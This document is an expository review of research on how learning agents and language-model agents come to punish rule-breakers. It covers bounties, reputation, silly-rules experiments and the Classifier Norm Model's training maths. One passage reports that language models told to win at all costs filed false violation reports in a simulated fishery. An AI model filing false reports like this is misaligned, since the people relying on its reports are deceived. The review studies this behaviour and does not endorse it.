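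A more serious problem is that the fine rewards agents for guessing what their partner will do, whether or not that action deserves punishment. At the end of the 64-agent game, about 60 agents cooperated and 4 defected, so naming defection would earn an agent about 10 points a step on average (160 × 4/63), and naming cooperation would earn about 150. A self-interested agent should therefore fine cooperators.

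About 14 agents did so, including all the defectors, but about 50 kept naming defection. Those 50 may have stopped trying alternatives, since random exploration had fallen almost to zero by then. Schmid and colleagues offer the same explanation for the two-player game, where learning settled on cooperation even though they found cycles of changing strategies and no stable equilibrium. The high rate of cooperation may therefore depend on when exploration stops.

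### Bounties, reputation and third parties

A punisher might also benefit from a good reputation. Dasgupta and Musolesi, in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested whether this is enough. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and the researchers ran each version twenty times. Everyone could see everyone's reputation, which changed as follows:

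| Action | Change in reputation |
|---|---|
| Cooperating | +1 |
| Defecting | −1 |
| Punishing a defector | +2 |
| Punishing a cooperator | −3 |

In some versions, agents used these scores to choose a partner at the start of each episode. A popular agent played more games and so had more chances to earn.

Punishing cost the punisher 10 points and the target only 3, whereas in the token game the target lost three times as much as the punisher. Dasgupta and Musolesi therefore added a bounty for punishing defectors:

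punisher's net reward = −10 + bounty

With a bounty of 12, the punisher gained 2 points, and every version of the group reached cooperation. With a bounty of 7, the punisher lost 3 points, and reputation and partner choice didn't make up the loss. Agents never learned to punish, and no version reached cooperation, probably because the benefit of a better reputation came in a later episode, through other agents' choice of partner, which was too late for the agents to connect it with punishing.

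With the larger bounty, Dasgupta and Musolesi could compare direct punishment, where an agent punishes its own partner, with third-party punishment, where an agent judges a game it took no part in. At first, many agents in the direct-punishment groups punished cooperators. Punishment of defectors increased after about episode 140, and cooperation rose quickly around episode 350. Punishment then became rare, which put less pressure on the remaining defectors to cooperate, and cooperation levelled off below that of the third-party groups.

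Third-party groups learned to cooperate earlier, but never stopped punishing cooperators. The researchers suggest that defectors disappeared before all the agents had learned whom to punish. Groups with both kinds of punishment cooperated soonest and most, yet earned the least, because they had twice as many chances to make mistakes that reduced their rewards. Groups with direct punishment and partner choice earned the most. A high rate of cooperation is therefore not enough to show that punishment has helped.

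The bounty gives agents a motive to punish, but it requires someone to already know who deserves punishment. The game itself identified defectors and rewarded whoever punished them. Similarly, agents in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) receive a fixed bounty for punishing marked agents.

### What an agent has to know

| Motive | Why punishing or paying benefits the agent | What it must know about the others |
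|---|---|---|
| Envy (Hughes and colleagues) | It reduces a gap in rewards | Every agent's recent rewards, at each step |
| Learned incentives (Yang and colleagues) | It changes others' behaviour in the agent's favour | Their policies and learning steps, or their observations, actions and rewards |
| Fine kept by the punisher (Schmid and colleagues) | The punisher collects the fine | At most, the share that cooperated last time |
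| Bounty (Dasgupta and Musolesi) | The game pays the punisher | The last moves of the two players it is judging, plus reputations in some versions |

The first two motives depend on other agents' rewards, which rival companies may not want to share. The fine requires almost no information about those rewards, but it gives agents no reason to prefer punishing defectors. The bounty gives them a reason, but only because the designer built the rule into the game.

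Designers can also reward an agent for agreeing with its group, as Vinitsky and colleagues do with a pseudoreward in the Classifier Norm Model. This requires a public record of sanctions but not access to the other agents' rewards.

### Language models with no training in punishment

Language models already have habits from their general training, so researchers can test whether they will pay to sanction others without being given a motive to do so. In the token game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Players in the group with sanctions could spend tokens to reward others as well as to punish them, and a reward token cost the giver 1 and gave the recipient 1. The game hid players' identities and reshuffled their labels every round, so players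 could not build reputations or retaliate against a particular player for earlier rounds.

The table compares some of the models with people in the earlier human experiment that inspired the game.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
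| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The models without special training in reasoning mostly joined the group with sanctions and cooperated, but they hardly punished anyone. The reasoning models punished more relative to how often they rewarded, and most of them contributed less. One o1-mini player in the group without sanctions explained that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

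Replacing punishment with rewards takes many more tokens. A player that contributes all 20 tokens gives up 15.4, so fully compensating all seven players would take about 108 of their 140 sanctioning tokens every round. Six punishment tokens are enough to leave a lone holdout worse off than if it had contributed, and none are needed when everyone contributes. The reward tokens stay within the group, but its members have to keep spending them. Llama's groups contained no determined free riders, so its high contributions are weak evidence that it could deter one.

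Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these tests in early 2025 on models that are now old. Follow-ups from 2026 found models that punish readily but with little benefit. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In each of ten rounds, four players had 20 points each and could spend 1 point to take 3 from another player. Half the models punished in at least 97% of their runs. Median spending on punishment was 2.5 points per player per round.

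The option to punish usually raises contributions among people, but final-round contributions fell in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, in one case by 53% of the players' points. Contributions also tended to fall most in the models that spent the most on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models). Two Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

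One reason may be that there was little free riding to correct. Without punishment, seven of eleven models contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, whereas people's contributions normally decline. Results like these also depend on wording. In a separate prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

The punishment was also badly aimed in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). Players that contributed more were punished more, and punishment slightly reduced contributions at every model size tested. The models with the strongest tendency to punish contributors did so in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so the pattern can't have started as retaliation.

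Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026, so how those would behave remains unknown. The studies do show that an agent's willingness to punish at a loss to itself is of little use if it can't tell whom to punish. Self-interest can sometimes point it to the right targets. In a simulated fishery, Ye and Steinhardt found that models further trained on bad advice and insecure code mostly reported real violations, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch. Models told to win at all costs filed false reports far more often.

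## Learning to enforce a rule that the environment marks

Researchers can set aside the problem of whom to punish by having the game mark offenders. Agents then have to learn only how to punish marked agents and how to avoid being marked themselves. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* described such a game in January 2020. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the full results as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* in *PNAS* (2022). They found that groups learned to follow a useful rule sooner if they also had to follow a pointless one.

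### A poison that acts too late

Eight agents look for berries on a map of 33 by 12 squares, and each sees a 15-by-15 window centred on itself. The berries come in 24 colours. Each is worth 4 points, and they grow back so fast that agents hardly compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous, but no agent can see who is poisoned. The poison has no effect for the first 100 steps after an agent eats a pink berry, but from then on every berry it eats is worth 1 point instead of 4.

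An agent loses more than it gains by eating the poison. Suppose it eats a pink berry early in an episode and another berry every 10 steps after that. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Köster and colleagues used, the later losses are equivalent to about 11 points at the moment of eating, compared with a gain of 4. But the agent will have eaten about ten other berries before its rewards fall, and any of them could have been responsible. Working out which earlier action caused a later reward or loss is called the credit-assignment problem.

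People face similar problems with food. Those who live on maize can damage their health over many years unless they soak it in an alkaline solution. Many cultures that depend on maize soak it this way, often without knowing why.

A taboo can make the bad consequence come sooner. In the versions of the game with rules, an agent that eats a forbidden berry immediately appears in a different colour to the other agents. Any of them can then zap the marked agent, which loses 35 points, perhaps only a few steps after it ate the berry. The offender can't see its own mark. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), an earlier manuscript, explains that a mark visible to the offender would have solved the credit-assignment problem by itself.

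The experimenters decide which berries are taboo but leave punishment to the agents. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could publicly label an act unlawful but no officials enforced the law. Citizens had to shun outlaws and could take their property.

The game had three versions:

- **No rules:** no berry is taboo, so nobody is ever marked (5 populations).
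- **Important rule:** the poisonous berry is taboo (15 populations).
- **Silly rule:** the poisonous berry and one harmless berry are both taboo (15 populations).

Each population had 12 agents, each with its own neural network. Eight agents, chosen at random, played in each 1,000-step episode, and training lasted about a billion steps. Agents in the same population affect one another's learning, so the statistical tests treat each population as a single data point.

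### When a zap pays

Hitting another agent costs the punisher 20 points. If the target is marked, the game also pays the punisher 35.

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

If p is the probability that the target is marked, the punisher can expect to gain

15p − 20(1 − p) = 35p − 20

This is positive only if p is above 20/35, or about 57%. The true threshold is higher because chasing a target takes time. An agent that passes up two berries during the chase loses another 8 points, which raises the threshold to 80%. If it passes up four, even a certain hit leaves it with a net loss. A poisoned agent loses less by chasing, because it gives up only 1 point for each berry it misses.

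Once an agent can recognise the mark, it is rarely in much doubt about a target, so the threshold matters most at the start, before its network has learned to tell marked agents from unmarked ones. At that stage, p is the share of marked agents among those it happens to hit. Unless that share is above 57%, zapping loses points on average, and training makes it rarer. The agent therefore has to learn what the mark means before it stops using the beam altogether.

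Deterring an offender takes much less certainty. An agent gains 4 points from eating a harmless taboo berry and loses 35 if punished, so eating the berry raises its expected score only if the chance of punishment is below 4/35, about 11%. A successful zap also removes the mark, so each offender brings only one bounty, and a second punisher that fires a moment too late loses 20 points.

Even a correct zap lowers the group's total reward by 20 points, the value of five healthy berries. To make up for that, it has to prevent the poison from spoiling at least seven later berries, each of which would lose 3 points of its value.

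### Enforcement first, compliance later

Agents without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison, and they spent as much time poisoned at the end of training as at the beginning.

Populations with a taboo learned in a consistent order. They first stopped zapping unmarked agents, which quickly raised the group's total reward. Populations without rules stopped zapping even faster, because it never earned them a reward. The taboo populations then began to punish marked agents successfully much more often. Agents began to eat fewer taboo berries only after that, and punishments declined as offenders became rare.

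Agents spent steadily less time marked throughout, but this is poor evidence of compliance. Each successful zap removes a mark, so the time could also fall because punishers were getting faster. The number of taboo berries eaten is a better measure.

Once agents had learned to enforce the taboo and comply with it, groups with a taboo earned more reward than groups without one, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. The evidence for a norm is stronger than in the harvest experiment by Perolat and colleagues, because Köster and colleagues counted zaps on marked and unmarked agents separately, and the two counts moved in opposite directions early in training.

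### A pointless taboo that helps

The taboo on the harmless berry, a silly rule, seems purely wasteful because agents give up food they could safely eat, and each punishment for eating it destroys 20 points without protecting anyone from poison.

Early in training, populations with both taboos ate more taboo berries and punished more than populations with one taboo. Later they ate fewer taboo berries in total, although their map had twice as many. They also spent less time poisoned.

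To find out whether this increased the group's reward, Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared the 15 populations with both taboos with the 15 that had only the important one. The difference favoured the silly rule in three periods:

| Period | Steps of training | t (28 degrees of freedom) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300–400 million | 3.94 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 400–500 million | 3.26 | 0.003 |
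| 6 | 500–600 million | 2.43 | 0.022 |

Each of the ten comparisons could produce a false positive, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The results for periods 4 and 5 meet this threshold, but the result for period 6 does not. The effect in period 4 is large, at about 1.4 times the typical spread between populations. The 2021 manuscript has the same three test results but calls the periods the third, fourth and fifth, perhaps because the researchers counted from zero.

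The silly rule therefore helped the group earn more only in the middle of training. Later, populations with both taboos were still better at avoiding poison but no longer earned more in total. Köster and colleagues suggest in the manuscript that the burden of maintaining a useless taboo may have cancelled the benefit, or that the agents may have avoided poison in clumsy ways, such as moving more slowly in general. They call such drawbacks a strong argument against the usefulness of silly rules in the real world.

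### Practice as the explanation

Köster and colleagues attribute the result to a difference between enforcing a rule and complying with it. An enforcer has to notice a marked agent, get close, aim and fire, and these steps are the same whichever berry the offender ate. To comply, an agent has to recognise each forbidden berry before eating it, so it must learn every taboo separately.

The second taboo produces more offenders, which gives agents more practice at punishing. As they improve, they punish offences sooner and more reliably, so an agent can more easily connect the punishment with the pink berry it has just eaten.

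The payoffs suggest that the second taboo may also help by increasing the number of marked agents. A beginner that can't yet recognise the mark would then hit a marked agent more often by chance, so its zaps would lose less on average and it would be less likely to give up zapping before learning whom to zap. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of practice.

Neither effect would appear in a model where "punish" is a single move that every player can make perfectly from the start, and the second taboo would only reduce the players' rewards. Köster and colleagues (2022) say in a post for DeepMind, which has the same title as the journal paper, that the result is "only possible because our simulation focuses on learning".

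If practice is the cause, populations that punish more early on should later be better at avoiding poison. Köster and colleagues compared the number of punishments in the first 200 million steps with the time spent poisoned in the next 200 million. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more early on tended to spend less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79, p = 0.0004). Among those with both taboos, the correlation was weaker and could easily be due to chance (−0.39, p = 0.15).

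The manuscript gave the weaker correlation as −0.5 (p = 0.057) and suggested that populations with both taboos all punished so much that they differed too little for a clear correlation. Practice may also bring less benefit once there is plenty of it. But even the stronger correlation might have another cause, since a population that happened to learn quickly would probably do well on both measures. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that agents' reactions to one another could confound the result. They also tested agents one at a time in an otherwise empty room and found similar correlations.

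A more direct test would keep a single taboo but also mark some other agents at random, giving punishers more targets without adding a rule. None of the three versions of the game did this.

*NormGym* offers some indirect support for separating enforcement from compliance. A red cross appears on every agent that breaks the hidden norm, so the newcomer can see the offenders and would need to know little more to punish them. Complying is much harder, because the newcomer has to work out the rule from the crosses. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its task without a violation in 44.0% of tests, and in 90.7% when Li and colleagues told it the rule.

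They also trained a small vision-language model on some norms and tested it on other norms of the same type. Before training, it failed the task or broke the norm in every test. Training it to choose permissible moves raised its success rate to 2.0%, and training it to judge other agents' moves made no difference. Training it on both raised the rate to 13.7%. Learning to judge others may therefore help an agent comply, although this result comes from one small model that still failed most of the time.

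### What the game supplied

Enforcement is a single skill in this game partly because of how the game is designed. Breaking either taboo produces the same mark and the same bounty, so a punisher has nothing new to learn when the experimenters add a second taboo. Outside the game, someone who can spot a breach of a dress code may be unable to spot fraud. Chasing and aiming would still carry over from one rule to another, but a punisher might have to learn to recognise each kind of offender separately.

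The bounty matters even more. If the game pays B points for hitting a marked agent, zapping pays only if

p × B > 20

The threshold is the 57% calculated above when B is 35, and 80% when B is 25. If B is 20 or less, zapping never yields a net gain in points, even when the punisher is certain that the target is marked. More offenders would then give agents more experience of losing points, so the second taboo should lead them to stop punishing sooner. This prediction fits the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Dasgupta and Musolesi, in which agents never learned to punish when the bounty was smaller than the reward they lost by punishing.

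Köster and colleagues write that they supplied "an exogenously determined and hefty reward" for punishing, along with the classification of berries, and that they have not shown that punishment would evolve. Their explanation can account for how quickly a group learns a kind of punishment that is already rewarded, but not for why punishing is rewarded or how a group comes to forbid the poisonous berry. They also warn that a higher group reward under silly rules doesn't show that human societies have silly rules because of this benefit.

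Köster and colleagues suggest several possible sources for the missing reward. People may have a slight tendency to punish whatever others punish, which a group could strengthen by punishing those who don't. The habit could also have begun when people helped a victim retaliate and the victim rewarded them. The researchers expect that agents would also learn to punish those that ignored an offender if the game marked them, but did not test this.

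### Silly rules as a sign of who will punish

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gave an earlier explanation of silly rules that doesn't involve practice. In this explanation, people already know the rules and how to punish, but are unsure how many others would punish. Silly rules let them find out with little loss.

The paper's example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows, and they keep the arrows warm in smoke unless they are bundled in storage. On nine hunting trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used 9. These customs do little for hunting, but the group takes them seriously. Other villagers mock the one man who makes overlong arrows with brightly coloured feathers, and he doesn't socialise with them.

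In the model, some members of a group always punish violations and the rest never do. Each round has five steps:

1. Every member decides whether to stay or leave. Leaving is worth 0, and it never makes sense to return, because a member learns nothing while away.
2. The model pairs the remaining members at random and draws a rule for each pair. One member is the potential victim and the other is a bystander.
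3. Punishers pay a small cost c to signal that they will punish.
4. An outsider, the "scofflaw", obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it if not.
5. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the scofflaw obeys and loses 1 if it doesn't. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing.

If signalling doesn't reduce an agent's reward, membership is worthwhile as long as more than half the members are punishers. Members don't know the true share, so they estimate it as α/(α + β), where α is the number of punishers seen so far and β is the number of non-punishers, each added to a starting value that reflects earlier beliefs.

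Silly rules add interactions without reducing the number of important ones. If nine rules in ten are silly, a member sees ten bystanders for every important interaction, with nothing at risk in nine of those ten observations.

When signalling doesn't reduce members' rewards, more silly rules are always better. The proof considers a member who stays for 1/√(1 − d) interactions, where d is the proportion of interactions that involve silly rules, and then decides whether to leave. If d is 0.99, the member sees 10 bystanders and faces 0.1 important interactions on average. If d is 0.9999, the member sees 100 bystanders and faces 0.01 important interactions on average. As d approaches 1, members can learn the true share of punishers at almost no risk.

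Signalling usually does cost something, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members in each of three situations.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Starting values (α : β) | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 30 : 20 | More members leave as signalling costs rise |
| False alarm | 60% | 1.2 : 0.8 | With cheap signalling, more groups and members remain |
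| Real decline | 40% | 1.2 : 0.8 | With cheap signalling, groups collapse sooner |

The starting estimate is 60% in all three cases, but the smaller numbers mean much weaker confidence. In a stable group, seeing one non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 59%. After a false alarm, the same observation lowers it to 40%, and the member may leave a group that is still worth belonging to. With many silly rules, members can quickly correct such a mistake. When nine in ten interactions were silly, about 75% of groups survived for 250 time steps (long enough for each member to have 250 important interactions), with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived.

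When punishers really had become a minority, a quick collapse was the better outcome, because staying cost members more than leaving.

Silly rules harmed stable groups because members had nothing left to learn from them. With 60% punishers, a member gains about 0.1 per important interaction, given that it is the victim only half the time. If signalling reduces a punisher's payoff by 0.02 per interaction and nine interactions in ten are silly, the punisher loses 0.2 per important interaction, compared with 0.02 without silly rules, and would do better to leave.

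If silly rules help by providing practice, their benefit should fade once agents have learned to punish. If they help by providing information, the benefit should return whenever agents become unsure about one another, even if they are already skilled at punishing. The advantage in the berry game appeared in the middle of training and then disappeared, which fits the practice explanation. But the experiment didn't test the information explanation, because it included no later shock to make agents unsure about one another again.

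Both explanations assume that whoever enforces silly rules will enforce important ones too. In the berry game, this is likely because violations of both kinds of rule carry the same mark and bounty. In the earlier model, each member punishes either every violation or none. If people were strict about clothing but ignored theft, a newcomer who saw them enforce the dress code would wrongly expect them to punish theft too.

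Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider machines that learn rules by watching people. A machine that sees people enforce both important and silly rules may treat them as equally important. This works until following every rule becomes too burdensome, when the machine should give up the silly ones first. The language models that copied harmless quirks in Wynn and colleagues' debates did badly under this kind of pressure. When answers were limited to 200 words and the quirks were as long-winded as writing a sonnet first, the best model's accuracy and compliance with the real norm both fell by more than half. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying is burdensome.

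Machines that ignored silly rules completely could cause a different problem. If many self-driving cars never enforced the minor customs of the road, human drivers would have fewer chances to see whether others still cared about the rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether this would weaken a group as much as having fewer silly rules would, but they leave the question to future research.

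## How the Classifier Norm Model learns what to punish

In the game with poisonous berries, the experimenters chose the taboos, and the game marked offenders and gave a bounty to whoever punished them. Vinitsky and colleagues designed the Classifier Norm Model (CNM) for games with no list of offences and no bounty. An act counts as an offence only if agents have tended to zap others in similar situations, and each agent has to learn which situations those are from the public record of sanctions.

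A CNM agent has two neural networks. The norm classifier predicts whether the group would punish in a given situation, and the policy network chooses the agent's actions, including when to zap. The agent receives a pseudoreward for following the classifier's predictions, which links the two networks.

### What goes into the public record

Each sanctioning opportunity adds an entry with four parts: the agent that could punish, the agent it could punish, the context (what the potential punisher saw) and the outcome (1 for a zap, 0 for none).

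Suppose a grey agent, agent 7, is two squares in front of agent 3. If agent 3 fires at the next step, the entry is (3, 7, agent 3's view, 1). If agent 3 walks off to eat instead, the last number is 0, which counts as approval. The beam takes a short time to recharge after each shot. Steps during that time add no entry, so an agent that cannot fire does not count as approving.

In principle, the context could include everything the punisher has seen and done, but Vinitsky and colleagues use a single image of 88 by 88 pixels, which shows the punisher's usual 11-by-11 window. They compare this to seeing chocolate on a child's face and knowing that the child has stolen a cookie, without having seen the theft. In these games, an agent's colour similarly shows whether it has recently planted or cleaned.

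The classifier learns only from the context and the outcome, not from the identities of the punisher and its target. It therefore cannot learn to give more weight to one punisher than another, or to single out one agent unless that agent looks different. But each zap counts as one example of disapproval, so an agent that fires half of all the zaps supplies half of those examples.

The paper's appendix gives a maximum of 1,600 entries for 16 agents over 100 steps, or one per agent per step. This suggests that the researchers label whole views rather than pairs of agents. If a red agent and a grey agent are both in range, a zap labels the whole view as disapproved, and the classifier has to learn from other examples which agent prompted the zap.

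### Training the classifier

Each agent trains its own classifier on the group's record. The network is small, with two layers that pick out visual patterns and three that combine them into a prediction. It shares no layers with the policy network. Its output Ψ(c) is a number between 0 and 1 for each context c, and training adjusts the network to reduce the binary cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/M) × Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

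M is the number of entries and z is the outcome. The loss is largest for confident mistakes. If an agent zapped, the entry adds about 0.11 to the sum when the output was 0.9 and about 2.3 when it was 0.1.

With this formula, an ideal classifier's output would equal the frequency of zaps. If agents zapped in 5% of the cases that looked a certain way, the output would be 0.05. Zaps are usually rare compared with opportunities to zap, so the output might hardly ever reach 0.5.

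The appendix describes a different procedure. The researchers cut each episode into segments of 100 steps, then draw 32 entries with a zap and 1,024 without one. They average the two groups separately:

L = −λ × [(1/32) × Σ log Ψ(c) + (1/1,024) × Σ log(1 − Ψ(c))]

The first sum covers the zaps and the second covers the rest. The constant λ, set to 0.01, scales the classifier's loss relative to the rest of the agent's training. The paper omits the minus sign from this formula, presumably by mistake, since without it the classifier would be trained to be wrong.

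Because zaps and other entries are averaged separately, the 32 zaps together weigh as much as the 1,024 other entries, which changes what the classifier's output means.

### What the 0.5 threshold means

The agent treats an output of 0.5 or more as disapproval and anything lower as approval. This is a much weaker standard than requiring that most agents would zap in that situation. Vinitsky and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from the procedure in their appendix.

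Let p be the share of opportunities in one context that end in a zap, and q the share across all contexts. If the context makes up a fraction s of all opportunities, it supplies sp/q of the zaps and s(1 − p)/(1 − q) of the non-zaps. The two groups have equal weight, so the loss for this context is smallest when the output equals the first quantity divided by the sum of both. The s cancels out, leaving

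ideal output = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

This equals 0.5 when p = q. The table shows the outputs when agents zap at 2% of all opportunities.

| Zap rate in this context | Ideal output if every entry counts equally | Ideal output with balanced groups | Prediction with balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.33 | Approved |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.50 | On the threshold |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.72 | Disapproved |
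| 20% | 0.20 | 0.92 | Disapproved |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.98 | Disapproved |

In the 5% row, agents zap only one time in 20, yet the classifier predicts disapproval. The pseudoreward therefore encourages an agent to punish whatever the group zaps more often than average, even if most agents would not zap it.

Balancing the groups is a standard way to handle rare events. A classifier that never predicted a zap would be right 98% of the time in this example, but it would be useless. Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance*, studied balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on the rare class and the accuracy on the common one. The classifier that never predicts a zap scores only 50% on this measure. They proved that, under mild conditions, training with a balanced loss leads to the best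 possible score as the data grow, and that applying a suitable threshold to an estimated probability does the same. *Multiclass Classification via Class-Weighted Nearest Neighbors* (2020) also describes weighting the classes and moving the threshold as equivalent. Vinitsky and colleagues use balanced accuracy to judge their classifiers.

The formula describes an ideal classifier. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) notes that the guarantee applies in the limit of unlimited data. Each CNM agent has a small network and a record that changes as the group learns. The result also depends on averaging the two groups separately, as the appendix describes. If the code instead pooled the 1,056 entries into one average, and the overall zap rate were 2%, the threshold would be a zap rate of about 40% in a particular context.

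With the balanced version, the classifier will almost always label some contexts as disapproved, even in a group that rarely punishes. The overall rate q is an average across contexts, so unless agents zap equally often in all of them, the rate in some contexts must be above q.

This also reduces a problem with counting every missed zap as approval. Agents often fail to zap only because they are busy eating. If they are equally busy in every context, all the zap rates fall in the same proportion and the same contexts stay above average. Missed zaps can still mislead the classifier if agents are busier in some contexts than others, for example where berries are ripe.

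### The reward for punishing in line with the group

At each sanctioning opportunity, the agent's pseudoreward Ω depends on its action and on the classifier's prediction:

- **Zap, with disapproval predicted:** +α
- **Zap, with approval predicted:** −β
- **No zap:** 0

An agent that ignores an offender receives no penalty and only misses the chance to earn α. The pseudoreward is therefore a small internal incentive against second-order free riding, but agents can still leave the punishing to others.

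The policy network also receives the prediction as an input, either 0 or 1. The agent can therefore simply learn to fire when the input is 1, without working out again from the image whom the group would punish. The classifier uses the image from the previous step, while the policy network uses the current one, so a prediction can be out of date if a nearby agent has just changed colour.

Vinitsky and colleagues set β at twice α in both of their main experiments, but chose different sizes for the two games.

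| Setting | Allelopathic Harvest | Clean Up with Startup Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudoreward for a zap in line with the prediction (α) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Penalty for a zap against the prediction (β) | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Reward for one piece of food | 1 or 2 | 1 |

Making the penalty larger discourages indiscriminate zapping. If an agent ignores the prediction, its zaps earn pseudoreward on average only if the share that falls in disapproved contexts is above

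β / (α + β) = 2/3

With α equal to β, half would be enough.

Selfish zaps can still benefit an agent despite the penalty. If the classifier predicts approval, the agent gains from a zap that brings it more than β in extra reward from food, after discounting and allowing for the time the zap takes. In Allelopathic Harvest, this requires only a 40% chance of gaining an ordinary berry, or a 20% chance of gaining one of the agent's favourite colour. An agent that can freeze a rival and take a berry they both want will usually gain by doing so, whatever the group approves of.

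In Clean Up with Startup Problem, a zap against the prediction is worthwhile only if it brings more than two extra apples. That might happen beside a cluster of ripe apples, since the zapped rival cannot move for 25 steps. Vinitsky and colleagues also tested a version with α and β both at 0.9, where one extra apple is enough.

If the classifier predicts disapproval, an agent that zaps a grey rival to freeze it and take a nearby berry earns both the berry and the pseudoreward α. Neither the record nor the pseudoreward distinguishes punishment from competition in this case.

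In Allelopathic Harvest, the internal motive to punish weakens relative to eating as the group approaches a monoculture, because berries grow faster. On an evenly split map, an agent earns at most about 0.013 per step from berries if all agents get equal numbers, so an α of 0.2 equals the reward from about 16 steps of eating. In a monoculture of its favourite colour, the agent earns about 0.046 per step, and the same α equals only about 4 steps. Chasing an offender for 10 steps is therefore worthwhile at the start but not once the monoculture is established, unless the chase also brings food or improves others' behaviour.

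The researchers chose α and β after trying three pairs of values in Allelopathic Harvest and two in Clean Up with Startup Problem, always with β at twice α. The largest pair they tried in the first game was 0.8 and 1.6, four times the final values. Leibo and colleagues object to this kind of choice in reward-based models of norms, because there is no theoretical basis for deciding how many berries agreeing with one's group should be worth.

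### How the policy learns

Each agent trains its policy to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ × (rₜ + Ωₜ₋₁)

where rₜ is its game reward at step t, Ωₜ₋₁ is the pseudoreward for its previous action, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The sum runs over all future steps. The two kinds of reward teach the agent different things. It learns to punish in line with its group mainly from the pseudoreward. It learns to comply from the game reward, because being zapped costs it time and, after a second hit, 10 points.

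Vinitsky and colleagues train the policy with an actor-critic method, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic evaluates them (*A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Here the critic estimates the discounted reward the agent can expect from its current situation, and training compares the result of each action with that estimate.

For example, suppose the critic's estimate is 1.50 just before an agent zaps a grey neighbour, and its estimate for the next step is 1.40. If the zap earns 0.2, and the one-step delay is ignored, the result is

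0.2 + 0.99 × 1.40 ≈ 1.59

This is 0.09 above the estimate, so the agent becomes slightly more likely to zap grey neighbours. If the classifier had predicted approval, the agent would have lost 0.4 instead, for a result of about 0.99. That is 0.51 below the estimate, so zapping would have become less likely.

The training method is Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C). According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it runs many learners in parallel, and the variety of situations they encounter makes training more stable. With parallel training, however, the policy may have changed by the time the learner uses an experience. Vinitsky and colleagues correct for this with V-trace, which Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues introduced in *IMPALA* (2018). V-trace weights each experience by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older policy that chose it.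 If an agent zapped when its chance of doing so was 4%, and that chance is now 2%, the experience gets a weight of one half. V-trace also caps the weights so that a few unlikely actions cannot dominate the training.

Training also includes a small bonus for randomness, which keeps the policy from settling on one action too early. A second addition, contrastive predictive coding, improves the memory that the policy relies on. It trains the agent to identify from memory which of several nearby moments came a given number of steps later, up to 20 steps ahead. This task does not add to the agent's reward.

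None of these methods is specific to norms, and the ordinary agents that Vinitsky and colleagues use for comparison also learn by A3C. The norm-specific parts are the classifier, the use of its prediction as an input to the agent, and the pseudoreward. Training for reward does not change the classifier directly, so an agent cannot increase its reward by adjusting its own predictions. But the agent's zaps enter the public record and influence what every classifier learns next.

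### How a weak pattern grows

This feedback produces what Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect, in which a small difference in whom agents zap grows into a group-wide pattern. The initial difference can come from random exploration or from competition for food.

Suppose agents in Allelopathic Harvest encounter grey and red neighbours equally often, and zap grey ones at 3% of opportunities and red ones at 2%. The overall rate is 2.5%. The formula above gives an ideal output of 0.55 for grey neighbours and 0.44 for red ones. Zapping a grey neighbour earns 0.2, and zapping a red one loses 0.4.

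The size of the pseudoreward depends only on which side of 0.5 the output falls, so a gap of one percentage point produces the same rewards as a gap of fifty. Agents learn to zap grey neighbours more often and red ones less often. If the rates move to 10% for grey and 1% for red, the outputs become 0.66 and 0.15, which gives the classifiers a much clearer pattern to learn from.

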